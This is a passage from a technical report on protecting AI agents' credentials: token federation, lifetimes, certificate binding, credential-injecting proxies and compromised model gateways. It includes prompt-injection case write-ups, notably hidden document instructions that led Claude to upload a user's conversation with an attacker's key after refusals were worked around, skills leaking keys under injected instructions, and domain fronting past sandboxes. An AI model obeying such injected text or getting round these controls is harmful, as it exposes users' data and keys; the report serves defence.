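| Lifetime | 3,600 seconds | The token lasts an hour at most |

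None of these values is secret, so developers can keep them in ordinary configuration files. When the agent runs, the exchange goes as follows:

1. Kubernetes writes an identity token into a file that the agent can read. The token states which cluster issued it, which program it belongs to, which service it is for and when it expires, and the cluster signs it with a private key.
2. Anthropic's software library, which the agent uses to call the model, reads the file and sends the token to Anthropic, along with the identifiers of the rule, the organisation and the service account.
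3. Anthropic checks the signature against the cluster's public keys, checks the dates, and compares the token's contents with the rule.
4. If everything matches, Anthropic returns an access token for the service account.
5. The library sends the access token with every request to the model and repeats the exchange before it expires.

Anthropic also accepts each identity token only once if the token has its own identifier, so someone who copies the token after the agent has used it can't exchange it again. Anthropic rejects identity tokens with a total lifetime of more than an hour unless an administrator raises that limit for the issuer.

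When an exchange fails, the caller sees only "Authentication failed", whichever check went wrong. A more specific message would help an attacker work out what the rule requires. Staff can find the actual reason in the authentication history in Anthropic's console.

### How long an access token lasts

Two things determine the lifetime of Anthropic's access tokens: the lifetime set in the rule, R, and the time left on the identity token, I. Anthropic takes the smaller of R and twice I, but never less than 60 seconds:

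**lifetime = max(60, min(R, 2 × I))**

If the rule allows 3,600 seconds and the identity token has 600 seconds left, the access token lasts 1,200 seconds (20 minutes), because twice the remaining time is less than the rule's limit. The table shows other cases, in seconds.

| Lifetime in the rule | Time left on the identity token | Access token lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 3,600 | 600 | 1,200 |
| 3,600 | 3,000 | 3,600 |
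| 3,600 | 20 | 60 |
| 86,400 | 3,600 | 7,200 |

In the last row, an administrator has set the maximum of 24 hours, but the program's access token lasts only two. By default, Anthropic refuses identity tokens that last longer than an hour, so twice the identity token's remaining time can't exceed two hours. A 24-hour access token requires changing the issuer's settings as well as the rule.

Anthropic intends the doubling rule to stop an access token from outliving the identity behind it by more than a small margin, but with a one-hour rule the margin can be as much as 30 minutes. In the first row, the access token works for ten minutes after the identity token expires.

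The library first tries to replace the access token 120 seconds before it expires. If that fails, it keeps using the old token. From 30 seconds before expiry, a failed exchange raises an error and the agent's request fails. For the 1,200-second token, these thresholds fall 1,080 and 1,170 seconds after issue. If Anthropic's exchange service or the company's own identity provider goes down just before a refresh, the agent has about 90 seconds before it stops working.

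This risk arises more often with shorter-lived tokens. A ten-minute token needs replacing every eight minutes, and a one-hour token every 58 minutes. A token with the minimum 60-second lifetime is already past its first refresh point when Anthropic issues it, so the library would try a new exchange at almost every call.

Very short access token lifetimes can also cause failures under the single-use check. Suppose Kubernetes replaces the identity token file every 45 minutes and the rule allows ten-minute access tokens. After eight minutes the library reads the file again and sends the identity token it has already used. Anthropic rejects it as a replay, and the agent stops soon afterwards. The setup wizard in Anthropic's console suggests a lifetime of 600 seconds, so companies that accept it should check how often their platform replaces the file. An administrator can turn off the single-use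 check, but this removes the protection for every rule that relies on the same issuer, so a longer access token, such as the support company's one hour, is the better solution.

### OpenAI and the large clouds

OpenAI's version follows the same steps. An administrator registers an identity provider and creates a mapping, which serves the same purpose as Anthropic's federation rule. A mapping matches only if all its conditions hold. OpenAI issues a token only if exactly one active mapping for the requested provider and service account matches, and it never combines the permissions of several mappings.

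| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Identity providers | Any that follows OpenID Connect | Those covered by OpenAI's setup guides |
| Permissions | Scope set in the rule | The service account's, unless the mapping narrows them |
| Certificate as proof of identity | No | Yes |
| Longest access token | 24 hours, or 2 hours with default issuer settings | 1 hour |
| Access token if the identity token has 600 seconds left | Up to 1,200 seconds | Up to 600 seconds |

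The last row differs because OpenAI has a simpler rule. An access token expires no later than the identity token or certificate used to obtain it.

Neither OpenAI's token exchange nor Anthropic's returns a refresh token, a longer-lived secret that a program could use to get new access tokens without proving its identity again. The program therefore has to present a current identity token or certificate each time it needs a new access token. If the company running the program shuts down that identity, access to OpenAI ends within an hour, and nobody has to find and revoke a key.

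Programs with certificates make the exchange over a mutual TLS connection. OpenAI checks the program's certificate against an authority that the company has registered, and the mapping links the certificate's name to a service account. This suits the support company, whose programs already have certificates for their internal connections.

The large clouds offer their own equivalents. A program running on AWS can take on a role, one on Azure can use a managed identity, and one on Google Cloud can use an attached service account. The platform supplies temporary credentials, so the program can call the cloud's models without a stored key. All three also let programs running elsewhere exchange an identity token for temporary credentials.

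Cloud providers still offer static keys as a simpler option, which can undo the benefit of short-lived tokens. On AWS, a program that uses Anthropic's models normally signs each request, but it can send an API key instead. Administrators can prevent this by denying the permission that API keys require.

### How federation fails

Federation moves the question of trust from a stored secret to the rule, the issuer and the program, and each of these can fail.

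A rule may match more programs than its author intended. A trailing asterisk in the subject matches any ending, so "system:serviceaccount:application:*" admits every Kubernetes service account in the application namespace, including ones added later. Without the last colon, "system:serviceaccount:application*" also admits accounts in namespaces such as "application-test". WSO2, which makes identity software, warns that if a rule checks only the issuer, any agent under that issuer could assume any service account.

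The issuer is especially weak evidence when many organisations share it. A program on Google Cloud gets its identity token from accounts.google.com, as Anthropic's *Use WIF with Google Cloud* explains, and so do every other customer's programs. Checking the audience adds little, because a stranger can request a token for the same audience. Anthropic rejects rules that check only the issuer and the audience, but it can't tell whether the remaining condition is narrow enough, so the rule should name one specific service account.

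An old API key can also keep the agent from using federation. Anthropic's library looks for credentials in a fixed order and uses the first it finds. It checks the environment variable ANTHROPIC_API_KEY before the federation settings, so a leftover key, in Anthropic's words, "silently shadows federation". The agent works normally, and the company believes that it no longer depends on a static key. An empty variable also takes precedence, but then authentication fails and somebody notices. OpenAI's coding agent Codex instead uses federation ahead of any key or stored login if either of its two federation variables is present.

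To migrate safely, the company sets up federation alongside the key and removes the variable from every place that sets it. It then runs Anthropic's "ant auth status" command inside the agent's environment to see which credential the library chose, and disables the old key. Any program that still depends on the key will fail at once, and staff can re-enable the key while they fix the program. The last step is to delete the key, because until then a copy in an old backup still works.

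The third weak point is the issuer. Anyone who obtains a cluster's signing key can create valid identity tokens for every program in the cluster, without being inside it. OpenAI warns about this in its Kubernetes guide. Making tokens single-use doesn't help, because the intruder can create more. A stolen cloud key can have a similar effect if it lets its holder request identity tokens. For example, a company that has removed every Anthropic key from its systems may still have an AWS key on a laptop, which a thief could use to get access to Claude.

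Anthropic suggests registering production and test clusters as separate issuers, so that someone who breaks into the test cluster can't impersonate production programs. Replacing stolen signing keys may not take effect immediately. OpenAI caches an issuer's public keys for ten minutes, so it could keep accepting tokens signed with a stolen key during that time. Disabling the mapping or archiving the rule first is safer.

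An intruder inside the agent's runtime can use the agent's own identity. They can read the identity token file, request an access token, and request another whenever the platform renews the file. While they remain inside, the token's short lifetime doesn't limit them, so the only limits are its scope, the rate limit and the spending cap.

Federation helps once the company removes the intruder, but an identity token stolen beforehand can still give them access. Suppose they copy a fresh one-hour token just before the company replaces the agent's pod. Anthropic checks the token's signature and dates, which remain valid after the pod has gone. If the intruder waits 30 minutes to exchange the token, it has 30 minutes left, which Anthropic doubles to an hour of access. That access ends 90 minutes after the theft, the latest possible time. At OpenAI, it would end 60 minutes after the theft. Archiving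 the rule when replacing the pod prevents the late exchange, and the company can create a new rule for the new pod.

The single-use check may also reveal an intruder who still has access. If the intruder and the agent both try to exchange the same identity token, the second exchange fails, and the authentication history shows the reason "jti_reused". The usual cause is a harmless retry, but the first such entry on an agent that has run for months without one is worth investigating.

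To keep the intruder from copying tokens in the first place, the company can hold them in a proxy outside the agent's environment.

### Tokens that only work with a certificate

Anthropic's and OpenAI's access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them, so a thief who finds one in a log can use it until it expires. An IP allowlist makes this harder, and Anthropic introduced organisation-wide allowlists in beta on 5 November 2026.

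A stronger method ties the token to the certificate of the program that uses it. Auth0, which sells login services, supports this for customers with an additional security package. The authorisation service puts a fingerprint of the program's certificate in each token it issues. When the program calls the API over mutual TLS, the API checks that the certificate on the connection matches the fingerprint in the token. Someone who steals both the token and the certificate still can't use the token without the program's private key.

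OpenAI supports mutual TLS but doesn't bind its tokens in this way. OpenAI's *Mutual TLS* explains that once a customer activates a trusted certificate authority for a project or the whole organisation, each request there needs an accepted client certificate as well as a key or token. A static key that leaks without a certificate is therefore useless. But OpenAI checks the certificate and the token separately, so an attacker who has stolen the support agent's token and broken into the billing agent could use that token with the billing agent's certificate, if the same authority issued both agents' certificates.

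| Credential | Thief who has only the token | Thief who also has another program's certificate and private key |
|---|---|---|
| Bearer token | Can use it until it expires | Can use it until it expires |
| OpenAI token with mutual TLS required | Refused | Accepted, if the same authority covers both programs |
| Certificate-bound token | Refused | Refused |

The support company can close most of this gap by registering a separate certificate authority for each OpenAI project and none for the whole organisation. The billing agent's certificate then fails in the support agent's project. OpenAI also lets customers restrict an authority to certificates with a particular name.

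With AWS, by contrast, a program signs its requests with a secret that it never sends, so someone who finds a signed request in a log can't use it to sign a new one. But someone who copies the secret itself, as in the decoy experiments, can sign any request.

*TLS-Session-Bound Access Tokens for OAuth 2.0* (Krishnan, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) proposes an even tighter limit. The program would sign a proof that combines a hash of the token with a value derived from the current connection, so a stolen token and proof would be useless on any other connection. The proposal is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, and the April version expired on 11 October 2026.

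None of these methods stops an intruder who controls the runtime and can use its private key. If the key is an ordinary file, the intruder can also copy it and use it elsewhere. If the key were kept in a hardware module that signs on request but never releases it, the intruder could use it only from the compromised machine.

A copied private key also needs a different emergency response. OpenAI doesn't check revocation lists, which certificate authorities use to announce that a certificate is no longer valid. If the support company revoked the certificate at its own authority, OpenAI would still accept it until it expired. The company would have to change the filter to exclude that certificate, or register a new authority, move its programs to new certificates and deactivate the old authority. Short-lived certificates, which a service mesh can renew automatically, reduce the need for either.

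## Keeping credentials outside the agent's environment

Short lifetimes and client certificates limit what a thief can do with a copied token. A company can also prevent the copying by storing the credential where the agent can't read it. A credential-injecting proxy, which runs outside the agent's environment, adds the credential to the agent's requests on their way to the provider.

### How an agent leaks what it holds

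Operators often supply credentials in environment variables, which are named values that a program receives when it starts and normally passes on to any program it launches. Ordinary software also receives credentials this way, but it runs only the code its developers wrote. An agent with a shell tool runs commands that a model writes based on whatever text it receives, and one short command prints every variable, including the credentials.

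Credentials stored in files are just as exposed. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* warns that even read-only access to a folder of code can reveal credentials in places such as .env files, cloud providers' credential files and package managers' settings. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes nine agents in production at a healthcare technology company. One agent's shell start-up file held 12 API keys, including a GitHub token and credentials for Amazon Bedrock. Another agent kept all its credentials in a file that every process on the machine could read.

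Credentials can also leak through tool output, which is less obvious. A script that prints a token for debugging shows it only to the developer who runs it, but when an agent runs the same script, the runtime adds the output to the prompt. The runtime then sends the token to the model provider with every later call and may copy it into logs and session records. Anyone who can talk to the agent can also ask it for the token.

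*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi et al., 2026) describes five stages by which a secret causes harm: someone introduces it, the system copies it, an injection or a model error triggers its disclosure or misuse, it authorises an action, and, if it is long-lived, it keeps working elsewhere. Keeping the secret out of the agent's environment prevents most of the copies. But an agent that holds no secret can still be tricked into an action the company has authorised, so hiding credentials doesn't replace checks on actions.

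### Credential leaks in agent skills

Skills, the reusable instructions that agents load for particular tasks, often include code. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, randomly sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills on the marketplace SkillsMP. They searched the text and code for careless handling of credentials and found 3,156 candidates.

They ran each candidate with Claude Code in an isolated container that held fake credentials. In three runs they made an ordinary request, and in three more they injected instructions into the content the skill read. Three researchers then reviewed the 1,427 skills that behaved suspiciously and confirmed that 520 of them leaked credentials, with 1,708 separate issues in total. They judged 83 of these skills malicious and 437 careless. The careless skills leaked in four ways.

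| How the credential leaked | Issues | Skills |
|---|---|---|
| The skill printed it in its output or logs | 1,007 | 352 |
| The developer wrote it into the code, documentation or settings | 249 | 107 |
| The skill passed it in a command line or web address | 110 | 77 |
| The skill left it in a temporary file, cache or command history | 5 | 5 |

Printing accounts for 73% of these issues. One skill for Google Workspace printed its access and refresh tokens, and the agent's runtime put them into the prompt.

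The 520 skills that can leak credentials are 3.1% of the sample, which suggests about 5,200 across the marketplace. The real number may be higher, because the search could miss unusual code and each test run stopped after two minutes. The study did not count how many people have lost credentials. Of the affected skills, 237 behaved normally in ordinary use but leaked credentials when they read injected instructions.

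Fixing a skill doesn't undo its earlier credential leaks. After Chen and colleagues reported the problems, developers fixed 91.6% of the cases of hardcoded credentials, but the same credentials remained in more than 50 independent copies of the repositories.

Keeping credentials out of the agent's environment would protect a user from the careless printing in this study, because the skill would not have the user's credentials to print, but it would not protect developers who publish their own keys inside a skill.

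### The proxy, step by step

Suppose the support company now uses Anthropic's API instead of its own model server. It runs the proxy in a separate zone, where the model gateway used to be. The runtime holds only a placeholder credential, a string such as "proxy-managed" that no provider accepts. The network lets the runtime connect to the proxy but not to the internet.

1. The runtime sends its request to the proxy, with the placeholder in the authentication header, the part of a web request that normally carries the credential.
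2. The proxy identifies the runtime by its certificate and looks up the rules for that agent.
3. It checks the destination, method and path. The support agent may only send prompts to Anthropic's message function, /v1/messages.
4. It checks the size of the request, the model, the output limit and any special options.
5. It deletes every authentication header in the request and writes one with the company's credential.
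6. It opens an encrypted connection to Anthropic, verifies Anthropic's certificate and forwards the request. It doesn't follow redirects, because they could carry the credential to another site.
7. It removes the credential from the reply, in case an error message repeats it, and passes the reply to the runtime.
8. It logs the caller, time, path, token counts and any refusal, but not the credential.

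In the fifth step, the proxy has to delete every authentication header because Anthropic accepts API keys and OAuth tokens in different headers. If the proxy replaced only one, it could forward an attacker's credential in the other.

The proxy can exchange its own workload identity for short-lived tokens, so it doesn't need a static key either. If the proxy does use one, staff can rotate it in one place without restarting the agents.

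By comparing the proxy's log with the ticket database, the company can also detect an intruder who sends extra requests through the runtime. Comparing the provider's count with the runtime's log would miss these requests. If the proxy forwarded 4,000 requests on a day when 300 tickets needed about 1,500, something other than tickets caused the rest.

### Four ways to build it

Anthropic's guide describes running the agent in a container with no network connection. Even a hijacked agent can then reach the outside only through a Unix socket, a special file that programs on the same machine use to exchange data. A proxy on the host listens at the other end and can restrict destinations, add credentials and log traffic. The operator still has to choose and configure the proxy, and the guide suggests established programs such as Envoy.

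Docker sells a ready-made credential proxy for coding agents on a developer's machine. According to Docker's *Manage credentials*, the proxy runs on the host, intercepts the sandbox's web traffic, and overwrites the authentication header on encrypted requests to approved domains. The credential normally stays in the host's keychain, but on Linux machines without one, Docker stores it in an ordinary file protected only by file permissions.

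Docker documents several limits of its proxy. The proxy does not add the company's credentials to unencrypted requests or remove any that the agent supplied, so the network rules must block unwanted destinations. For custom secrets, the proxy replaces placeholders only in headers. It masks those secrets in replies, even when they are encoded, but can miss a secret that a service splits across several fields. The rules for API keys specify domains and headers but not paths, so a hijacked agent could use any function that the key permits on an approved domain.

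Maiti's design for the healthcare agents uses a sidecar, a second container in the agent's own pod. The agent sends model requests to a local port, and the sidecar adds the API key, limits the rate and size of requests, and forwards them only to listed destinations. A network policy also limits each agent's outgoing connections.

Kubernetes applies network policies to whole pods, so a policy that lets the sidecar reach Anthropic also lets the agent's container reach it. A hijacked agent could therefore bypass the sidecar and connect to Anthropic with an attacker's key. The support company avoids this by running its proxy in a separate pod and allowing only that pod to reach the internet.

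*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) gives the agent even less freedom than a proxy that checks arbitrary web requests. The agent must ask a broker, a trusted program on the same machine, for permission to perform one kind of action, such as sending requests of a fixed shape to one path on one host. The broker returns a handle that works only in that session. Each use of the handle needs a new sequence number, a one-time value and a timestamp, so an attacker can't replay a copied message. The broker also rejects any request that already contains an authentication header.

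Jin and colleagues prompted agents to reveal an API key under three systems. The key leaked in every trial with the two systems that gave it directly to the agent. It never leaked with CapSeal, because the agent didn't have the key. They also tested whether an agent could use a credential for something outside its permissions. No attempt succeeded under any system, including the two without CapSeal's checks, so this test doesn't show whether those checks work.

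Docker and CapSeal handle SSH, the standard way to log in to remote machines, differently. By default, programs in Docker's sandboxes can request signatures made with the host's SSH keys but can't copy the keys. Jin and colleagues reject this approach because it is hard to restrict what a hijacked agent could use the signatures for. CapSeal's broker instead runs the approved remote command itself, so some existing tools need changes.

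| Form | Where the credential is | How the agent reaches it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's socket design | With a proxy on the host | A socket file in a container without a network | The operator must write all the rules |
| Docker | On the host, usually in its keychain | The host proxy intercepts web traffic | Rules for API keys cover domains, not paths |
| Maiti's sidecar | In a second container in the pod | A local port | The agent shares the sidecar's network permissions |
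| CapSeal | With a broker on the same machine | Requests for specific actions | Each new kind of action needs a definition, and the system is a prototype |

Other companies sell the same basic design. NVIDIA (2026) describes a router in its OpenShell product that removes any credential the agent supplies and inserts the real one. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, offers a proxy that adds authentication headers outside its sandboxes.

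### A vault experiment

Kenney and colleagues tested Corvic Security Vault, a product of their employer, Corvic AI, on the company's platform on 27 September 2026. The vault stores credentials for outside services. Code that an agent runs in Corvic's sandbox names a service, and the platform adds the credential to requests sent to that service's address.

The researchers ran two experiments, one with access to GitHub and the other with access to FRED, the economic database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. They wrote down the expected result of each of 16 probes in advance, and all 16 results matched.

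A request to GitHub succeeded even though the code contained no credential, which showed that the vault was working and the sandbox had a connection. The code found no credential in its 20 environment variables, in 12 common file locations or in its own copy of the request. Three services that echo back what they receive showed no credential, and OpenAI's API rejected a request because it lacked one. The cloud metadata addresses didn't respond.

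The FRED service never worked because the vault was set to send the key in a header, while FRED requires it in the URL. FRED rejected the request, and nothing leaked. A proxy therefore has to send each key in the format its provider requires. Header-only replacement, as in Docker's custom secrets, couldn't supply a key to a service like FRED.

Sixteen probes on one platform are a basic check of whether the product works as intended. The researchers didn't test the cases a determined attacker would probably try first: redirects, an approved service under the attacker's control, and tricks that change which machine a domain name points to.

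### A redirected model address

A flaw in Claude Code shows what a placeholder can and can't prevent. Claude Code reads some settings from a file in the project folder so that a team can share them. One setting, ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL, names the server that receives model requests, and companies use it to direct traffic through their own proxies.

Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), researchers at the security company Check Point, found in *Caught in the Hook* that an attacker could publish a repository whose settings named the attacker's server. When a developer opened the folder, Claude Code sent its first requests to that server before showing the prompt to trust the folder. Each request contained the developer's full API key.

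The flaw, CVE-2026-21852, has a severity score of only 5.3, and Anthropic fixed it in version 2.0.65, according to The Hacker News (2026). Customers normally can't download files they have uploaded, but an attacker with a stolen key could also get around this restriction. Donenfeld and Vanunu used a key from the same workspace to have Claude copy such a file, and they could download the copy. They could also delete files or add new ones.

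Since the fix, Claude Code asks whether the developer trusts a folder before it sends the first request. Backslash Security's *Your Claude Code Token Might End Somewhere You Don't Expect* (2026) describes the remaining gaps, based on tests up to version 2.1.220 in July. Claude Code still obeys the setting in a folder the developer has already trusted, even if someone changed the file later. Trust in a parent folder also covers everything below it. In scripted mode, which automated build systems use, Claude Code doesn't ask about trust at all. Backslash reported this to Anthropic, which classed the report as "Informative".

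A placeholder protects the credential in all these cases, whether or not Anthropic changes the program, because the attacker's server receives a string that no provider accepts. This works only if the real credential is absent from the agent's entire environment, including the file where Claude Code stores a developer's login.

The placeholder protects the credential but not the rest of the request. Donenfeld and Vanunu saw file names and recent commit messages in the redirected traffic. The attacker's server can also pose as the model and propose tool calls, as a dishonest router can. Blocking the agent's direct internet access prevents both the leak and the impersonation. In Anthropic's container without a network, a request to the attacker's address fails.

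### An allowed domain and the attacker's own key

Attackers could send data out through an approved domain even before Claude Cowork existed. In October 2025, Claude's code interpreter, a sandbox for running code, could by default reach only a short list of domains. Most were for installing software packages, but the list also included Anthropic's API.

Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* demonstrated an attack that used instructions hidden in a document. When the user asked Claude to analyse the document, Claude saved the user's latest conversation to a file and ran code that uploaded it to Anthropic's file storage. The code used the attacker's API key, so the file went to the attacker's account. Each upload could be up to 30 MB. Claude refused many attempts before the researcher found a version that worked reliably.

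The researcher reported the attack on 25 October, and Anthropic closed the report within an hour as out of scope. By 30 October, Anthropic had confirmed that such flaws were in scope and that it had closed the report by mistake. In January 2026, two days after the release of Claude Cowork, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed the same method against it.

No company credential left the sandbox in these attacks, so a placeholder alone would not have helped. The table compares the defences in both cases. In the last two rows, the agent can send traffic out only through the proxy.

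| Defence | Redirected model address | Upload with the attacker's key |
|---|---|---|
| List of allowed domains | Blocks it, unless the attacker controls a listed domain | Lets it through |
| Placeholder, with open internet access | Attacker gets the prompts but no usable key | Lets it through |
| Proxy that replaces credentials | Blocks it | The file goes to the company's own account |
| Proxy that also restricts paths | Blocks it | Blocks it |

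A proxy needs to both replace the agent's credentials and restrict which paths it can reach. If it only replaced credentials, a hijacked agent could still upload files to the company's own storage, where another agent might later read the planted text as instructions. Path rules alone would let the agent send customer data to the message function with the attacker's key, and the prompt would run under the attacker's account. Limiting the company's token to inference adds another barrier, because the provider would refuse the upload even if a mistake in the path rules let it through.

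Rejecting an unexpected credential is better than silently overwriting it. The support agent always sends the placeholder, so any other value in an authentication header means something is wrong. The proxy can refuse the request and raise an alarm. Anthropic's new proxy for Cowork works this way.

Even a permitted request can leak data if it tells the provider to fetch a web address that contains the data. For Cowork, Anthropic therefore also blocks headers that would make its servers fetch outside content. The support company's proxy should accept only the request options that the agent uses, as CapSeal does with its fixed request shapes.

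### What a compromised agent can still do

While the proxy is running, an intruder who controls the runtime doesn't need the credential, because the proxy will authenticate any prompt they send through it. At the limits set for the support agent, this would cost the company about $2 a minute, including cached text, and use up the $3,000 monthly cap in about 25 hours.

The proxy's main advantage over a short-lived token is that the intruder can't take the access away.

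| Where the credential is | While the intruder controls the runtime | After the company replaces the pod |
|---|---|---|
| Static key in the runtime | Can use it from anywhere | Works until someone revokes it |
| One-hour token in the runtime | Can use it from anywhere and renew it | Can work for up to 90 minutes after the theft |
| Either one in a proxy | Can only send requests through the proxy | No access, if the proxy rejects the old pod's certificate |

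For the support agent, 90 minutes at $2 a minute comes to $180, a small gain because the token already has a narrow scope and low limits. At the unrestricted rate of $50 a minute from the earlier example, the same 90 minutes would cost $4,500. A proxy therefore helps most when the credential is static, broad or expensive, such as a GitHub token that can change every repository.

How much an agent needs the proxy also depends on what it can run. The support agent has a fixed set of tools and no shell, so an attacker who only writes tickets has no easy way to read the agent's environment variables. A coding agent can read its own with one command, so it needs the proxy much more.

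Kenney and colleagues scored the remaining risks by multiplying likelihood by impact, with a maximum of 25. They judged that a vault lowers the risk of pasted secrets from 25 to 4, but the risk of indirect prompt injection only from 25 to 12. The risk of a credential with too many permissions falls only from 20 to 15, because the vault doesn't change what the provider allows the credential to do.

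Security specialists disagree about whether a proxy should be the default. *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026) proposes a standard in which a broker can keep the credential and forward requests as a proxy, use the credential to obtain a short-lived token for the agent, or hand over the real credential and revoke it afterwards. Hartman recommends short-lived tokens wherever the service supports them, preferably tied to a key that the agent holds. He rates the proxy as the strongest isolation but would use it only as a fallback because it adds delay and can fail. He discourages handing over the real credential.

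The proposal is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which has not endorsed it. The March version expired on 30 September 2026. A later draft by Sweeney, which expires on 29 January 2027, is also meant to keep the underlying tokens away from agents.

Hartman's ranking makes sense if the credential is the only concern. But a short-lived token in the runtime doesn't stop an attacker from uploading data with their own key, so the support company needs a proxy on outgoing traffic anyway. Keeping the credential in that proxy takes little extra work. The company should still set scopes and spending caps first, because they limit what an intruder can do with either the proxy or a stolen token.

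### Encrypted traffic

A proxy can replace a header only if it can read the request. Model calls are easy to route through such a proxy, because Claude Code and many other programs let operators choose the server address. The runtime sends its request to the proxy, which can read it and then encrypts it for the provider.

Other services are harder to handle because programs usually encrypt their traffic all the way to the destination, so an ordinary proxy can read only the destination's name. The agent can exploit this through domain fronting, in which the unencrypted part of a connection names an approved site and the encrypted part names a different one. By default, Anthropic's open-source sandbox software checks only the unencrypted name, and its guide warns about this.

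To inspect or change encrypted traffic, the proxy has to decrypt it and then encrypt it again. The operator installs the proxy's certificate authority in the agent's environment so that the agent accepts the proxy in place of the real site. Anyone who steals that authority's private key and can intercept the agent's traffic can impersonate any website to the agent. The proxy can also read everything the agent sends, including customer data. Some programs ignore proxy settings or refuse the substitute certificate.

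A tool outside the agent's environment avoids this problem because it makes the authenticated request itself when the agent calls it. The support company's refund tool already holds the payment credential this way, so the runtime never receives it. For an agent that uses a few known services, separate tools are simpler than decrypting all its traffic. A coding agent that downloads packages from many places may need the decrypting proxy.

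### Delay and outages

Measurements suggest that the delay a proxy adds hardly matters for model calls, though Hartman lists it as a weakness. Jin and colleagues found that CapSeal added a median of 0.15 milliseconds to a web request. They used local test servers and no live model, so a real proxy that checks long prompts would take longer. Maiti puts a model's response time at 500 to 3,000 milliseconds, so even a ten-millisecond proxy delay would add at most 2%. The delay would matter more with a remote broker or a tool that makes thousands of small requests.

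A more serious drawback is that if the proxy stops, every agent that depends on it stops too. The support company can run two copies on separate machines and replace them one at a time. It also has to decide what happens when part of the system fails. Hartman's draft says that the broker should issue no credentials if it can't check its rules or write to its log. At a support desk, tickets would then wait until staff fix the fault.

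During an outage, staff may be tempted to paste a real key into the runtime to get the agent working again. The key then tends to stay there, and the company loses the protection without noticing. Hartman recommends an emergency procedure that requires two people, expires after 30 minutes by default and leads to a review.

An intruder who takes over the proxy gets the credentials themselves, so Hartman suggests splitting it in two. One part decides whether to allow a request and never handles credentials, and the other handles credentials but acts only on signed decisions from the first. As with the model gateway, the company should build the proxy from established software and keep its own code short.

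Running a separate proxy for each agent limits what one break-in exposes. For example, an intruder who takes over a support agent's proxy gets that agent's one inference-only credential but can't reach the billing agent's credential.

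## Gateways that hold many providers' keys

Running a separate proxy for each agent is hard to manage once a company has dozens of agents and buys models from several providers. Many companies instead send all their requests through one gateway that holds the provider keys for every agent. One of the most widely used is LiteLLM, an open-source program that supports about 140 providers, according to TechRadar's *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway*. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026) explains that companies use it to call many models in a single format, manage keys and costs in one place, and change providers without rewriting their code.

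An intruder who takes over such a gateway can get all the company's provider keys at once. During 2026, attackers twice put malware into LiteLLM's releases, exploited flaws in its code, and sent AI agents to look for exposed copies.

### Virtual keys

A gateway keeps the real provider keys and gives each application a virtual key, a static key that only the gateway accepts. An administrator creates virtual keys with the master key, which has full control of the gateway, and sets limits on each one. Suppose the support company starts buying models from OpenAI and Google as well as Anthropic. Its virtual keys could look like this:

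| Virtual key | Permitted models | Monthly budget | Requests per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support agent | One from Anthropic, with one from OpenAI as a backup | $3,000 | 20 |
| Billing agent | One from OpenAI | $1,000 | 10 |
| Staff experiments | Two cheap ones from Google | $200 | 5 |

The gateway then handles a request from the support agent as follows:

1. The agent sends its prompt to the gateway with its virtual key.
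2. The gateway looks up the key and checks its expiry date, permitted models, remaining budget and rate limit.
3. It replaces the virtual key with the company's Anthropic key, converts the request to Anthropic's format and forwards it.
4. When the reply arrives, it works out the price from the token counts and adds it to the agent's total.
5. It logs the call and returns the reply.

Because the gateway learns the exact price only after the reply, simultaneous requests can overshoot a budget. If an agent with $1 left sends 20 requests at once and each costs $0.50, a gateway that doesn't reserve money in advance may approve them all and let the agent overspend by $9.

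Virtual keys limit the harm when someone steals a single agent's key. The thief can use it only from a machine that can reach the gateway, and only within its limits. An administrator can revoke the key without changing anything at the providers.

Virtual keys give no protection if the gateway is compromised. A gateway can store a virtual key as a hash, because it only has to recognise the key when an application presents it. But it has to recover a provider key in full to send it to the provider, so an intruder inside the gateway can recover it too, even if the database is encrypted. The intruder can then call the provider directly, limited only by the provider's own scopes and caps and not by the gateway's budgets and model lists.

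Microsoft (2026) investigated a compromised LiteLLM gateway. The attacker's code ran inside the gateway's process and searched its environment variables for model providers' API keys, the master key, database connection strings and the login for the administration page.

An attacker who takes over a gateway can also gain its cloud permissions. SiliconANGLE's *Darktrace finds AI gateway with Amazon Bedrock access hijacked for cryptomining* (2026) describes an Amazon virtual machine named "LiteLLM-Proxy" whose cloud role gave it access to Bedrock. The intruder only mined cryptocurrency on the machine, but its role would have been worth more to someone who resells model access.

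### Two poisoned releases

In a supply-chain attack, the attacker plants malicious code in software that victims install. On 24 March 2026 at 10:39 UTC, an attacker published LiteLLM 1.82.7 on PyPI, the public index from which Python developers install packages. Version 1.82.8 followed soon after. LiteLLM's own account, *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff), says the packages were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them.

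According to HackerNoon's *I Spent 48 Hours Responding to the LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), the malware in version 1.82.7 ran when a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy code. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python processes at every start, so the malware ran with any Python program on the machine, including programs that never used LiteLLM. It collected SSH keys, cloud tokens, environment variables, Kubernetes secrets and cryptocurrency wallets. Willison's (2026) list also includes database password files and command histories, which often contain passwords people have typed. FutureSearch, the company that first reported the package to PyPI, adds in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that the malware spread to Kubernetes clusters.

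The attackers, a group called TeamPCP, had compromised the security scanner Trivy five days earlier. LiteLLM's automated build and release system didn't pin Trivy to a specific version, so it ran the malicious one, which stole the token for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI.

In August, the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153 GB archive of data stolen in the March attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of AWS, Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce. The figure, reported in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026), counts companies with data in the archive and doesn't measure how many of them intruders later attacked.

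The second attack came on 21 October. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* summarises the project's own analysis of the cause:

1. On 27 May, a configuration file containing the master key of an experimental LiteLLM platform went into a public code repository. The team noticed and flagged the exposed keys, but nobody revoked the master key.
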